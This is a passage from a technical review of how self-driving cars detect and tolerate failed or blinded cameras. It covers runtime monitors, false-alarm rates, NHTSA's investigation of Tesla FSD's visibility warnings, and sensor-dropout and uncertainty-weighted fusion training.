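ClearSightNet marks two kinds of region in the camera image. In the first, the camera provides no useful information because mud, dust or snow is on the lens, or because the sun has saturated the pixels. In the second, visibility is reduced but not lost, for example by water droplets, heavy rain, glare or fog. The network also outputs the percentage of the image affected by either problem. Bajpayee suggests that a car could block its self-driving functions from engaging when the percentage is high, prompt the driver to clean the lens, or give less weight to what the camera detects.

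Processing each image takes about 1.3 milliseconds on the integrated graphics processor of NVIDIA's Xavier computer. Even checking six cameras one after another would take only about 8 of the 33 milliseconds between images.

The percentage of the image affected is a poor measure of danger on its own. Five per cent could be a patch of sky or the only visible stretch of lane edge, and the PilotNet experiment with shifted image regions suggests that the lane edge matters much more for steering. The mask shows where the damage is, so engineers could give more weight to the regions that the steering network relies on. ClearSightNet also puts mud and a saturating sun in the same category, although wiping the lens fixes only the mud. It would presumably give a perfect score to a frozen image from a clean camera.

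### Comparing the camera with other sensors

A gyroscope measures how fast the car is turning, and software can estimate the same thing from how the camera image shifts. The difference between them is

r = |ω_camera − ω_gyro|,

where ω is the turning rate. In a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a car at 50 km/h turns at about 16 degrees a second. If the image has frozen, the camera's estimate is zero and r is 16 degrees a second, far above normal measurement error. This comparison can also detect a delayed image, which the earlier checks can miss, because the gyroscope registers the start of the turn before the image does.

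On a straight road, though, the gyroscope and the camera both give a turning rate of zero, so comparing them can't detect a frozen camera until the car turns. A car that steers by a frozen image of a straight road may never turn, in which case the two rates will agree until it leaves its lane. Comparing forward speed works better here, because the wheels keep rotating while the image stays still.

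A car can check one camera against another where their views overlap. On the nuScenes car, that leaves out the 40 degrees straight ahead, which only the front camera covers. Radar covers the same direction by different means. If the radar detects a vehicle 40 metres ahead and the camera system does not, one of them is wrong, but the car cannot tell which from the disagreement alone. The radar may have picked up a reflection from a metal sign. With a third independent sensor, the software can go with the majority, unless one cause affects two of the sensors at once. Fog affects several cameras at once, and so does a blown fuse that supplies them all.

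### Images unlike the training data

All the checks so far look for a particular fault. Another kind of monitor learns what normal driving looks like and flags anything different, so it may detect faults that nobody listed in advance.

One common version uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. Engineers train it only on normal driving. It should rebuild familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the monitor measures the reconstruction error,

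E = (1/N) Σ (xₚ − zₚ)²,

where xₚ is a pixel in the original image and zₚ is the same pixel in the rebuilt one. *DeepGuard* (2021) uses this error to monitor driving systems, with a threshold based on a tolerated false-alarm rate. One example in the paper uses a rate of 0.02, which means that 2 per cent of normal readings exceed the threshold. If each image gives one reading, that makes 2,160 false alarms an hour at 30 images a second.

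A frozen image of a normal street passes this test every time. A black image may also pass, because it has no detail for the autoencoder to get wrong. The result depends on the autoencoder, and engineers can check theirs in advance by running a black image through it.

Other monitors estimate the driving network's uncertainty. For example, engineers train five copies of the network from different random starting weights and compare their steering. The copies should nearly agree on a familiar road but may disagree on a strange image, and the monitor raises an alarm when the spread is large. With a black image, each copy of a network like DAVE-2 outputs its own constant, so the spread is a fixed number that engineers can measure before the car drives. If the constants happen to be close, the monitor misses every blackout. It also misses a freeze, because the copies agree on the frozen image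 as well as they did when it was new. A model's stated confidence can fail similarly. Qwen3.5 stayed confident under glare while its accuracy fell.

*MarMot* (2023) tests the driving network's consistency. It alters the image in a way that should have a predictable effect on the steering, runs the network again and compares the two outputs. If the image is flipped left to right, for example, the steering should change sign, so in its simplest form the check raises an alarm when

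|f(I) + f(flip(I))| > τ,

where f is the driving network and τ is the threshold. Other checks darken or blur the image, which should hardly change the steering. These two can't detect a blackout at all, because a darkened or blurred black image is still the same black image. The flip check compares the constant c with itself, so the left side of the formula equals 2|c|, and the alarm sounds only if the network happens to steer strongly on black.

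### How well the monitors have worked

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) presents SelfOracle, an autoencoder-based monitor that tries to predict when a simulated car steered by a neural network is about to crash or leave the road. SelfOracle detected 72 to 77 per cent of these events, with false-positive rates of 10 to 11 per cent. DeepRoad, an earlier method, detected 32 per cent at a false-positive rate of 9 per cent. In a second comparison, the false-positive rate was lower, at about 5 per cent, but SelfOracle detected only 55 to 59 per cent of the events.

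A false-positive rate of 5 per cent would be far too high for a production car. Even if the monitor made only one decision a second, it would produce 180 false alarms in an hour of normal driving.

SelfOracle's warning time looks better. Images showed signs of an upcoming failure as much as 6 seconds ahead, and the monitor's performance declined only gradually as the researchers asked for earlier predictions. They caution that the simulated tracks may explain part of this, because the anomalies were designed to increase smoothly. Fog that thickens over ten seconds gives a monitor time to respond, but a camera that goes black gives no warning, which leaves only the time the car takes to leave its lane, perhaps 0.6 seconds in a bend.

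MarMot's tests on a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot, included anomalies that did not make the robot fail. In one of these, an "external filter" on the first circuit, the flip check had a false-positive rate of 50 per cent and the darkening check had a rate of 23 per cent. The rates for the blurring check, the increased-contrast check and SelfOracle's autoencoder were all below 10 per cent.

Whether those alarms were false depends on the monitor's job. An alarm about a filter that the robot can handle is a mistake if the monitor is supposed to predict crashes, but it may be correct if the monitor is supposed to report changes in the camera's view. Published false-positive rates therefore can't be compared without checking which definition of a false alarm each study used.

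A monitor may also predict failures without detecting anything about the camera. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) trained a monitor on the internal values of the planner VAD to predict when VAD's planned path would be far from the human driver's. It reached an AUROC of 0.868, where guessing gives 0.5. A second monitor, given only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path, reached 0.924. Advani concludes that a monitor can predict failure well from a network's internal values even if those values add nothing to what can be observed from outside the network.

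The second monitor may have learned mostly which situations are difficult. For example, a fast car covers more ground in three seconds, so the same relative error in its path is larger in metres. Such a monitor could score well on ordinary drives and still miss a camera blackout, especially with a planner like the version of VAD whose path hardly changed when Li and colleagues gave it blank images.

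The monitor can also be outside the car. *Infrastructure-based End-to-End Learning and Prevention of Driver Failure* (Buckman, Sreeram and colleagues, 2023) describes FailureNet, which was built for junctions in a miniature city. It tracks the positions and headings of approaching vehicles and warns cross-traffic about dangerous ones, including those with perception errors. It was more than 84 per cent accurate on the physical cars. Mud on a car's camera can't affect FailureNet, but FailureNet can't detect the problem until the car starts driving abnormally. Its accuracy also depends on what share of the test cars were faulty, since a monitor that never raises an alarm would be 99 per cent accurate if only one car in a hundred had a fault.

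### 108 false alarms an hour

A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of normal images sounds very good. But a camera at 30 images a second takes 108,000 images an hour, so the monitor produces

108,000 × 0.001 = 108

false alarms an hour, or one about every 33 seconds.

The usual remedy for false alarms is to wait for several flagged images in a row. If errors on different images were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging any given five consecutive images would be about 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. A false alarm would then occur about once in a million years of driving. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres in the 0.17 seconds between the last good image and the fifth bad one.

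The estimate of a million years is wrong because successive images are nearly identical. If low sun on a wet road triggers the monitor once, it will probably trigger it again 33 milliseconds later. Suppose the monitor still flags 0.1 per cent of normal images, but the flags come in bursts, as the lost frames did, and each flag has a 0.9 probability of being followed by another. The monitor then produces 10.8 bursts an hour, and about 66 per cent of them last long enough to set off the alarm.

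| Flagged images required in a row | False alarms per hour, independent errors | False alarms per hour, errors in bursts | Time since last good image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 10.8 | 0.03 s |
| 5 | Practically none | 7.1 | 0.17 s |
| 15 | Practically none | 2.5 | 0.5 s |
| 30 | Practically none | 0.5 | 1.0 s |

With bursts, waiting for five images removes only a third of the alarms. Waiting for thirty reduces them to one every two hours, but by then a car that lost its view in a sharp bend may already be out of its lane.

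Waiting also makes real faults harder to detect if the monitor is imperfect. Suppose it flags each faulty image with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Getting five flags in a row then takes about 10 images on average, or 0.34 seconds. At a probability of 0.5, it takes 62 images, or about 2 seconds. Correlation can make this worse too, because the same patch of mud appears in every image and a monitor that misses it once may miss it every time.

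A better approach is to combine checks with different weaknesses, for example by requiring both a high reconstruction error and a mismatch with the wheel speed before raising an alarm. Low sun may increase the autoencoder's reconstruction error without affecting the wheel-speed comparison. However, the car then misses any fault that only one of the two checks can detect, so simple checks, such as the one for missing images, should be able to raise an alarm on their own.

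The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how often cameras fail. If a camera failed once in 1,000 hours (an assumed figure), 7.1 false alarms an hour would mean 7,100 false alarms for every real one, and drivers would soon ignore the alarms.

### The investigation of Tesla's warnings

The most prominent dispute over whether production cars can detect that their cameras are blinded concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2024. Its opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

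On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents, still with one death. The alleged problem had narrowed from FSD not reacting properly to poor visibility, as in 2024, to the failure of its "degradation detection system" to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this system in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar from its cars.

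NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A working radar might have exposed such an error because its readings would have conflicted with the cameras', though NHTSA does not claim in the summary that radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

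Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected 3 of the 9 incidents" if the cars had had it at the time. Even in those three, an earlier warning might not have prevented the crash, and the analysis suggests that the update would have made no difference in the other six. NHTSA did not know in March when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and raised concerns about both the original and the updated detector.

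Tesla's general position is that drivers must stay attentive and intervene when necessary, according to Reuters reporting relayed in FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. The company also said in April 2025 that a new "direct photon-counting" method prevents glare from degrading camera performance. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment when NHTSA upgraded the case, according to Ecoloauto's *L'enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla*.

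Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended the company's decision to use cameras without radar. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), an article sharply critical of Tesla, quotes private messages in which he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. He argued that no such radar existed when Tesla made its decision and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. This argument is partly persuasive, because a radar whose readings often conflict with those of a working camera causes false alarms. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar has been available for years.

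In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 sets of questions and demands for documents. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for much of what an outside engineer would need to judge a blindness detector:

- the thresholds, and the counts of true and false positives and negatives
- the time from the first appearance of glare, fog or dust to its detection, and from detection to the driver's alert
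- the changes that Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the system to miss more real cases
- the reasons for a change in 2024 that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime

A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver who is looking away may miss a real warning. NHTSA also spent four years on a separate inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, which it closed in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That inquiry was not about blinded cameras, so it is weak evidence of how many false alarms a blindness detector could safely cause.

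The nine incidents can't provide a detection rate because they all ended in a crash, which leaves out drives on which the system warned the driver in time. The true number of crashes may also be higher, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data prevented it from identifying all of them consistently. The incidents also weren't controlled tests of a blocked lens. They involved glare, fog and dust, in which a person may also see poorly, and the version of FSD each car had been running was still an open question in the July letter, so the crashes are not clear evidence about end-to-end controllers.

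Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the crashes, the alerts and the false braking. An engineering analysis can end in a recall or the closing of the case. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after another Tesla crash on 13 October 2026, mentions neither outcome and gives the March upgrade as the latest step.

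## Can training or extra inputs make a controller tolerate a failed camera?

A car that detects a failed camera still needs a controller that can drive with the remaining inputs. Adding a second sensor does not guarantee this, because a network always trained with both sensors may never learn to steer with only one.

### Two sensors and one steering command

Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each measure x, the steering correction that would bring the car back to the middle of its lane. A very simple controller adds their readings, a and b, with fixed weights:

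u = w_a · a + w_b · b.

While both sensors work, the readings a and b both equal x, so the steering u is correct whenever w_a + w_b = 1. Every such pair of weights gives zero training error, but the pairs produce very different steering when one reading drops to zero.

| w_a (camera) | w_b (LiDAR) | Steering with both | With LiDAR alone | With camera alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | x | 0.5x | 0.5x |
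| 1 | 0 | x | 0 | x |
| 3 | −2 | x | −2x | 3x |

The third controller steers perfectly when both sensors work. With the LiDAR alone it steers the wrong way, and with the camera alone it steers three times as hard as it should, even though the remaining sensor measures x correctly in both cases.

Real networks can have a similar problem. *See What Matters* (2026) describes robot-arm policies that were trained with two cameras, one showing the whole scene and one on the wrist, and then run with the wrist camera alone. The ordinary policy had learned to rely too much on the missing view and used the remaining one poorly.

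### Sensor dropout

In *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017), Liu, Siravuru and colleagues proposed a remedy called sensor dropout, which randomly removes whole sensors during training. It adapts dropout, a common method that randomly switches off individual units of a network.

With M sensors, each either on or off, there are 2^M combinations. Liu's group excluded the one with every sensor off, leaving 2^M − 1. Their simulated car had three sensors, so there were seven combinations. They began with all seven equally likely, so each sensor had a 3/7 chance of being off in any draw.

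Removing a sensor also shrinks the sums that the next layer computes, because fewer features contribute to them. To compensate, the method multiplies the remaining features by

α = (number of features from all sensors) / (number of features from the remaining sensors).

In Liu's car, the camera images supplied 87.9 per cent of the features, so α is about 8.3 (1/0.121) without the images and about 1.1 with only the images.

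In the two-sensor controller, α is 2 when one sensor is missing, so the weights must now satisfy three equations at once: w_a + w_b = 1, 2w_a = 1 and 2w_b = 1. The only solution is w_a = w_b = 0.5, which steers correctly with both sensors or with either one. Without the rescaling, no pair of weights would work in all three cases. The best compromise would be 2/3 for each, which steers a third too hard with both sensors and a third too weakly with one.

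Even if the car drives well with every combination, it may drive differently with each. It might take a bend tightly when it has the camera and widely when it has only the laser, so the steering would jump if the camera failed halfway round. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second training penalty, an auxiliary loss:

L_aux = λ Σ (μ_c(sᵢ) − μ̃_c*(sᵢ))².

Here μ_c(sᵢ) is the network's action in situation sᵢ with sensor combination c. The second term is the action that a slowly updated copy of the network computes for c*, the combination the learning algorithm currently rates best. The penalty, scaled by λ, pushes the network towards the same action for every combination.

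Liu and colleagues trained their controllers by reinforcement learning in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, on tracks without other cars. They used two learning algorithms, NAF and DDPG, and the penalty reduced the variance in steering between sensor combinations much more with NAF. With that algorithm, sensor dropout lowered the variance from 0.118 to 0.082, and adding the penalty lowered it further to 0.014. With DDPG, sensor dropout alone lowered it from 0.333 to 0.030, and adding the penalty hardly changed it but reduced the variance in acceleration from 0.043 to 0.014.

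In the best-known result, the group added mild noise to the sensor readings, and the controller with sensor dropout lost 9.8 per cent of its score while a baseline lost 51.7 per cent. But the baseline consisted of three single-sensor controllers and another network that chose between them, so the difference may be due as much to combining the sensors as to dropout.

In a separate test that blocked whole sensors, the controller trained without dropout did poorly, ordinary dropout helped somewhat, and sensor dropout helped most. The test assumed the car had already detected the failure, since the software rescaled the remaining features by the right α.

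The controller could drive even with both the camera and the laser blocked, because its third input, a list of ten numbers, included the car's position and heading relative to the middle of the track. Like the controller on the artificial-snow track, it could correct its drift without an image. These tests therefore show that sensor dropout lets a network use whatever information remains, which in this case was unusually good.

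### What training can recover, and what it can't

Mohta, Chou and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Sensor Modalities in Multi-Sensor Detection-Prediction Models*, applied the same idea to recordings of real traffic. Their network, built at Uber's self-driving division, detected other road users and predicted their movements but did not drive. During training, the group removed the camera and radar inputs with probability 0.2 each, and the brightness of the LiDAR reflections with probability 0.1. They always kept the LiDAR's distance measurements because the network could not work without them.

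They also trained separate networks that never had one of the inputs, which helps show why switching an input off causes a loss. If a network that never had radar does as well as one that has it, any loss from switching the radar off comes from over-reliance, and better training could prevent it. The table gives average precision, a detection score where higher is better.

| Missing input and road users | Ordinary network, nothing missing | Ordinary network, input missing | Sensor dropout, input missing | Trained without the input |
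|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar; vehicles | 85.8 | 81.2 | 85.3 | 85.8 |
| LiDAR brightness; cyclists | 72.9 | 63.7 | 72.2 | 71.6 |
| Camera; cyclists in its view | 79.1 | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.5 |

Sensor dropout recovered nearly all of the lost performance in the first two rows but almost none in the third, because there the ordinary network already did as well without the camera as a network that had never had one. The remaining 4.5 points were lost because only the camera supplied certain information about cyclists. The colour of a traffic light is an even clearer example in driving, since a LiDAR can't measure it however the network is trained.

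Much the same applies to loss figures for other systems. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that an object detector trained with sensors missing 15 per cent of the time kept 87.9 per cent of its main score without any camera, and 79.7 per cent without LiDAR. A detection score can't establish the paper's conclusion that this preserves "essential safety margins", because the 12 per cent drop without cameras could include a missed pedestrian in the vehicle's path. *MAMMOTH* (2026) tested an end-to-end controller for off-road vehicles with a colour camera, a thermal camera and 3D distance points. The controller drove reasonably well with one sensor switched off, especially at night, but losing the distance points raised collisions sharply.

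Mohta and colleagues also compared two ways of removing the camera in training. One fed the network a black image, and the other set the camera's features to zero just before the network combined them with the other features. The second method gave better results both with and without the camera, but it relies on a fault detector. If a camera goes black undetected, the network receives features computed from a black image instead of the zeros it trained with.

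*Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes the same choice for robot arms. A flag marks each camera as available or unavailable, and the model gives no weight to an unavailable camera, so its pixels don't affect the robot's actions. During training, cameras drop out either permanently, starting at a random moment, or in short bursts. The flag makes a frozen image harmless, but only if something first marks that camera as unavailable.

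Removing cameras during training is now routine for some robot models. *REKI* (2026) lists a removal rate of 15 per cent per camera in early training and 20 per cent in fine-tuning, and always keeps at least one camera. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) proposes removing the input the policy currently depends on most, instead of choosing at random. In the two-sensor example, this would mean removing the camera from the controller that gives it a weight of 1 and the other sensor a weight of 0, because that is the failure for which the controller most needs training.

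### A reliability estimate for every part of the image

Sensor dropout treats a camera as either present or absent, so it suits a blackout better than mud on one corner of the lens. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to estimate how reliable each part of its camera and LiDAR data is and to give the unreliable parts less weight (*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*).

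The training program damages clean data in eight ways for the camera and five for the LiDAR. With each damaged image it produces a mask, M, which is 0 where a pixel is untouched, 1 where the damage has destroyed it, and in between where the damage is partial. The severity, K, is the average of M over the image, expressed as a percentage. Because the program applies the damage itself, nobody has to label anything by hand.

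The method then works as follows:

1. One network processes the camera image and another the LiDAR data. Besides its usual outputs, such as road layout and distances, each network estimates its own uncertainty V at every position.
2. Training compares a clean and a damaged copy of the same scene. The target for the damaged copy is V_target = V_clean · e^(αM), so uncertainty should stay the same on clean pixels and rise with damage. For most outputs α is 3, which means that a destroyed pixel should be about 20 times as uncertain as a clean one.
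3. The ordinary training error counts for less where there is more damage, in proportion to 1 − M. The network therefore isn't penalised for failing to identify what the mud hides.
4. A third network combines the two sensors and plans four waypoints. It multiplies the features at each position by t · exp(−ηV), where η is a learned number and t is the sensor's share of trust.

The two sensors' trust shares add up to 1. They depend on the uncertainty in the better parts of each sensor's data, so a few bad patches hardly affect them. The software keeps each share between 0.15 and 0.85, in case a badly damaged sensor still provides something useful. On the road there is no mask, so the networks have to estimate V from the sensor data alone.

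The group checked these estimates by measuring how much average uncertainty rose under strong versions of each fault, some of them more severe than any in training.

| Sensor and fault | Severity in training | Severity in test | Uncertainty compared with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: blackout, whiteout or heavy snow | 100% | 100% | 37.5× |
| Camera: patches of noise | 10–40% | 45% | 5.8× |
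| Camera: flare | 10–45% | 70% | 22.8× |
| Camera: mud or debris | 5–30% | 59% | 11.8× |
| Camera: low light | 30–65% | 60% | 7.1× |
| Camera: motion blur | 23–68% | 91% | 29.1× |
| Camera: ghost images | 15–35% | 31% | 3.6× |
| Camera: colour shift | 1–7% | 11% | 1.1× |
| LiDAR: jamming | 100% | 100% | 57.9× |
| LiDAR: lost distant points | 20–55% | 52% | 6.2× |
| LiDAR: blocked wedge | 8–25% | 64% | 37.7× |
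| LiDAR: dust-like false points | 5–20% | 18% | 3.2× |
| LiDAR: measurement noise | 20–60% | 54% | 5.7× |

The uncertainty estimates extend to stronger versions of faults seen in training, since mud at twice the highest training severity raised uncertainty nearly twelvefold. The colour shift barely changed it. That may be harmless if the network's outputs barely depend on colour, but Tao and colleagues did not separately test how the colour shift affected driving.

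### Results on the simulated road

The closed-loop test used Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres, none of which appeared in training. For each route, the group picked one camera fault and one LiDAR fault at random and applied one or both to every frame. The table gives driving scores out of 100, averaged over three runs. TransFuser is an established controller that also combines camera and LiDAR features with learned weights, but it does not estimate how reliable the features are.

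| Controller | Camera damaged | LiDAR damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged sensor alone | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Both sensors, equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Variance-guided weights | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

A second sensor can fail to help. With a damaged camera and a clean LiDAR, the equal-weights controller scored lower than one with only the damaged camera.

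The variance-guided controller had the highest score in all three conditions. The standard deviations over three runs were 5 to 7 points, which makes its leads over TransFuser about 1.7 to 2.6 times their standard errors. It probably does perform better than TransFuser, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The cause of the lead is less clear. The controllers shared the same training recordings, but if only the variance-guided one was trained on the injected faults, some of its advantage comes from that training and not from the weights. The group tested the weights by switching them off. With about half the data from both sensors damaged, the median waypoint error was 1.3 metres without the weights and 0.3 metres with them. But this was an open-loop comparison on a network that had learned to plan with the weights in place, so removing them was likely to increase the error. A network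 trained without them from the start might do better than 1.3 metres.

When the camera is damaged and the LiDAR is clean, a car could ignore the camera. The simplest and most useful comparison missing from the table is a LiDAR-only controller in that condition, since the 16.8 was measured with damaged LiDAR. Such a controller would run red lights, so it would probably score badly, but its score would show how much a controller gains by using the undamaged parts of the image.

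### What a mask adds to a flag

In principle, a mask marking the blocked cells could be a large improvement over a single "camera faulty" flag. Tao's camera network divides the image into 5 × 22 = 110 cells. Suppose mud covers 22 of them. With only the flag, the software must either use all 110 cells, including the 22 bad ones, or discard them all, including 88 good ones that may contain a lane edge or a traffic light. With a mask, it can discard the 22 bad cells and keep the other 88.

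A mask also records where the damage is, and that determines what the LiDAR has to replace.

The mask's advantage over a flag depends on the damage being local. In a blackout every cell is equally bad, so the mask adds no information beyond a flag. Scattered dirt can have nearly the same effect, because the software rates each cell by its worst point. One speck in each cell could lower the weight of the whole image, even if the specks cover very little of it.

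This method fails completely on a frozen image, because the network processes one image at a time and would presumably give a stale one full weight. None of the thirteen faults is a freeze, a delay or a frame drop. For a frozen image, a flag from a simple check for repeated images would be more useful than the most detailed mask.

The weights also responded less to camera damage than the method's description suggests. As the damage to the LiDAR rose from nothing to 90 per cent, its average weight fell from 0.25 to 0.01. When the group damaged the camera instead, the camera's weight fell only from 0.50 to 0.38, still above the LiDAR's 0.34. The features may differ in size, so the weights don't measure influence exactly. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the two uncertainty estimates are on different scales, and that a total loss of signal calls for a separate health signal or a fallback.

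### Pictures of the road from another day

A car can also get information about the road from outside its own sensors. In *PriorEye*, Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini (2026) gave planners stored street-level images of the route ahead. The images came from Google Street View, but images from the car's earlier trips could also work.

The group sampled an image every 5 metres along each lane and converted each one in advance into a list of numbers. These lists take up 939 megabytes for about 6.5 square kilometres. During a drive, the software finds the car's lane from its position, follows the planned route forward and retrieves 20 lists, which cover about 100 metres. The planner combines them with its features from the current camera images. A learned gate sets how much the stored images contribute.

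Yeon and colleagues tested camera damage on the short plans of NAVSIMv2 by laying photographs of real dirt over the test images. The planner was GTRS-Dense, which, like DrivoR, scores a set of candidate paths and picks the best.

| Camera condition | Without street images | With street images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44.9 | 48.6 | 3.7 |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 | 45.1 | 5.1 |
| Handprints | 40.3 | 45.4 | 5.1 |
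| Frost | 34.6 | 38.1 | 3.5 |
| Mild mud | 42.3 | 47.9 | 5.6 |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 | 32.8 | 11.8 |

Under heavy mud, the ordinary planner lost 53 per cent of its clean score, and the planner with street images lost 32.5 per cent. The street images raised the score by 3.7 points with a clean camera and by 11.8 points under heavy mud, so about 8 points of the gain under mud are extra protection. They gave no extra protection against frost.

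The stored images can be wrong too, for example because the car has misjudged its position. As a safeguard, the planner can draw on a set of learned values, the same for every place, when the retrieved images don't fit. To test this, the group replaced the correct images with ones from a place 500 metres away. The score fell from 48.6 to 45.3, still slightly above the 44.9 of the planner without street images. A version without the safeguard fell to 38.5. The learned values received 29 per cent of the planner's attention (the weights with which it combines the stored information) when the images were correct and 97 per cent when they were wrong.

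Those tests used clean cameras. The planner recognises a bad match by comparing the stored images with its current view, and heavy mud would make that comparison harder. The safeguard is therefore most likely to fail when the car has a muddy lens and a wrong position estimate, which is also when the planner would depend most on the stored images.

An old street image can show a stop sign now hidden by snow, but not a car that has just stopped there. MemoryDrivoR had the same limit, and its stored images may also make a planner drive too aggressively. In the second stage of the clean test, adding them to DrivoR raised its progress score from 59.0 to 70.5 but lowered its score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 91.8 to 87.2. Two of the other three planners also scored slightly lower on avoiding them. The mud results include only the total score, so the gain there could come from staying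 on the road, driving further, or both.

### Losing one camera of several

Spare cameras have the advantage of showing current traffic. *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* provides the clearest closed-loop test of a camera lost mid-run. The test uses a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, flying between obstacles in a simulated room.

The study also reports success rates without any failure, which make the figures for the loss of one depth camera much more informative.

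| Cameras at the start | No failure | One switched off mid-run | One fewer from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

A drone that lost a camera in flight performed about as well as one that had never had it, so the sudden change itself did little harm, except perhaps when only one camera was left. Most of the drop in performance came from seeing less of the room, and each additional camera reduced that drop.

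The drone had trained with one to four cameras in random positions, so missing views were familiar. Its software also combined all the depth images into one map of the surroundings and supplied a mask of the directions that no camera covered. During training, the network had the additional task of reconstructing the map and the mask from its internal features. The average success rate was 0.88 with both the mask and this task, 0.76 with neither, and 0.66 with the mask alone. Giving a network information about its blind spots is evidently not enough unless training also gets the network to use it.

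These rates are not estimates for cars. In a real flight, the researchers switched off one camera and switched on another facing the opposite way. The drone stopped in the air, turned until the working camera faced the goal, and flew on. A car travelling at 50 km/h can't stop and turn on the spot like this, and it also needs to detect lane markings and traffic lights, which a depth camera does not measure.

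### Sensors that fail together

Redundancy works best when failures are independent. Suppose that each of two cameras fails on one trip in 1,000. If the failures have nothing to do with each other, both cameras fail on one trip in a million. Now suppose that 5 per cent of failures have a common cause that disables both. The chance of losing both rises to about

0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005,

or one trip in 20,000, which is 50 times as often. Adding a third camera would reduce the first figure to one in a billion. It would leave the second almost unchanged if the common cause disables all three. The figures are invented, but the pattern is general: once there are a few spares, the shared causes determine the risk.

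For cameras, such causes include a shared power supply, an overloaded computer, low sun, and lorry spray that covers the whole front of the car. Moving the cameras apart or giving them separate power helps with some of these. A sensor that works on a different principle helps with others, although the same spray can block a LiDAR.

The experiments hardly cover failures in which one cause affects both sensors. Tao tested with both sensors damaged but drew the two faults independently, so the tests represent coincidental faults more than ones with a common cause. A splash would tend to block the same side of both sensors, removing the overlap that the method depends on. In those tests, the camera's weight also rose as the LiDAR's fell, even though both sensors were getting worse, because the weights must add up to 1. The weights can indicate which sensor is better, but not that both are bad.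 The planner's separate uncertainty estimate is meant to rise when both are bad.

*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) describes an object detector that first learns to work from cameras alone and then learns to add LiDAR. Skipping the first step made the detector perform much worse when the LiDAR failed. The paper leaves most cases where camera and LiDAR fail together to future work.

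### The price of preparing for faults

Preparing a controller for a lost sensor can make it perform worse when all its sensors work. In the two-sensor example, suppose the camera's typical error is 1 unit and the LiDAR's is 3. With both working, the best weights are 0.9 for the camera and 0.1 for the LiDAR, which give a combined error of 0.95. The equal weights that sensor dropout produced give an error of 1.58, which is worse than using the camera alone.

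A large network can avoid much of this loss in clean performance by learning different weights for different combinations of sensors. Mohta and colleagues found little change in clean performance at their chosen rates of camera removal, but higher rates lowered it. Liu and colleagues report a slightly lower final score in training. The effect on clean performance is unknown for the variance-guided controller because every closed-loop test included a fault. Cameras work on almost every trip, so even a small loss in clean conditions could outweigh a large gain in rare failures.

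Training on injected faults can also make a test too easy. Tao's closed-loop test used new routes and random seeds, but the faults came from the same thirteen types as in training. A network may learn to recognise simulated mud, which is a few ellipses with darkened edges, and still miss real mud. In the open-loop test, the group also tried two kinds of mask that were not copies of any training fault, but one kind was again made of ellipses.

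In a stricter test, researchers would train a controller on seven of the eight types of camera fault, have it drive with the eighth, and repeat this for each type. PriorEye's results are less open to the objection, since Yeon and colleagues kept each planner's existing training procedure and added the dirt for the test. After fine-tuning on artificial disturbances, the Volkswagen completed its route with real mud on the windscreen, which is evidence that training on imperfect imitations of faults can carry over to real ones. None of the methods in this section has had a comparable test on a full-size car.

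## What should a car do once it cannot see the road?

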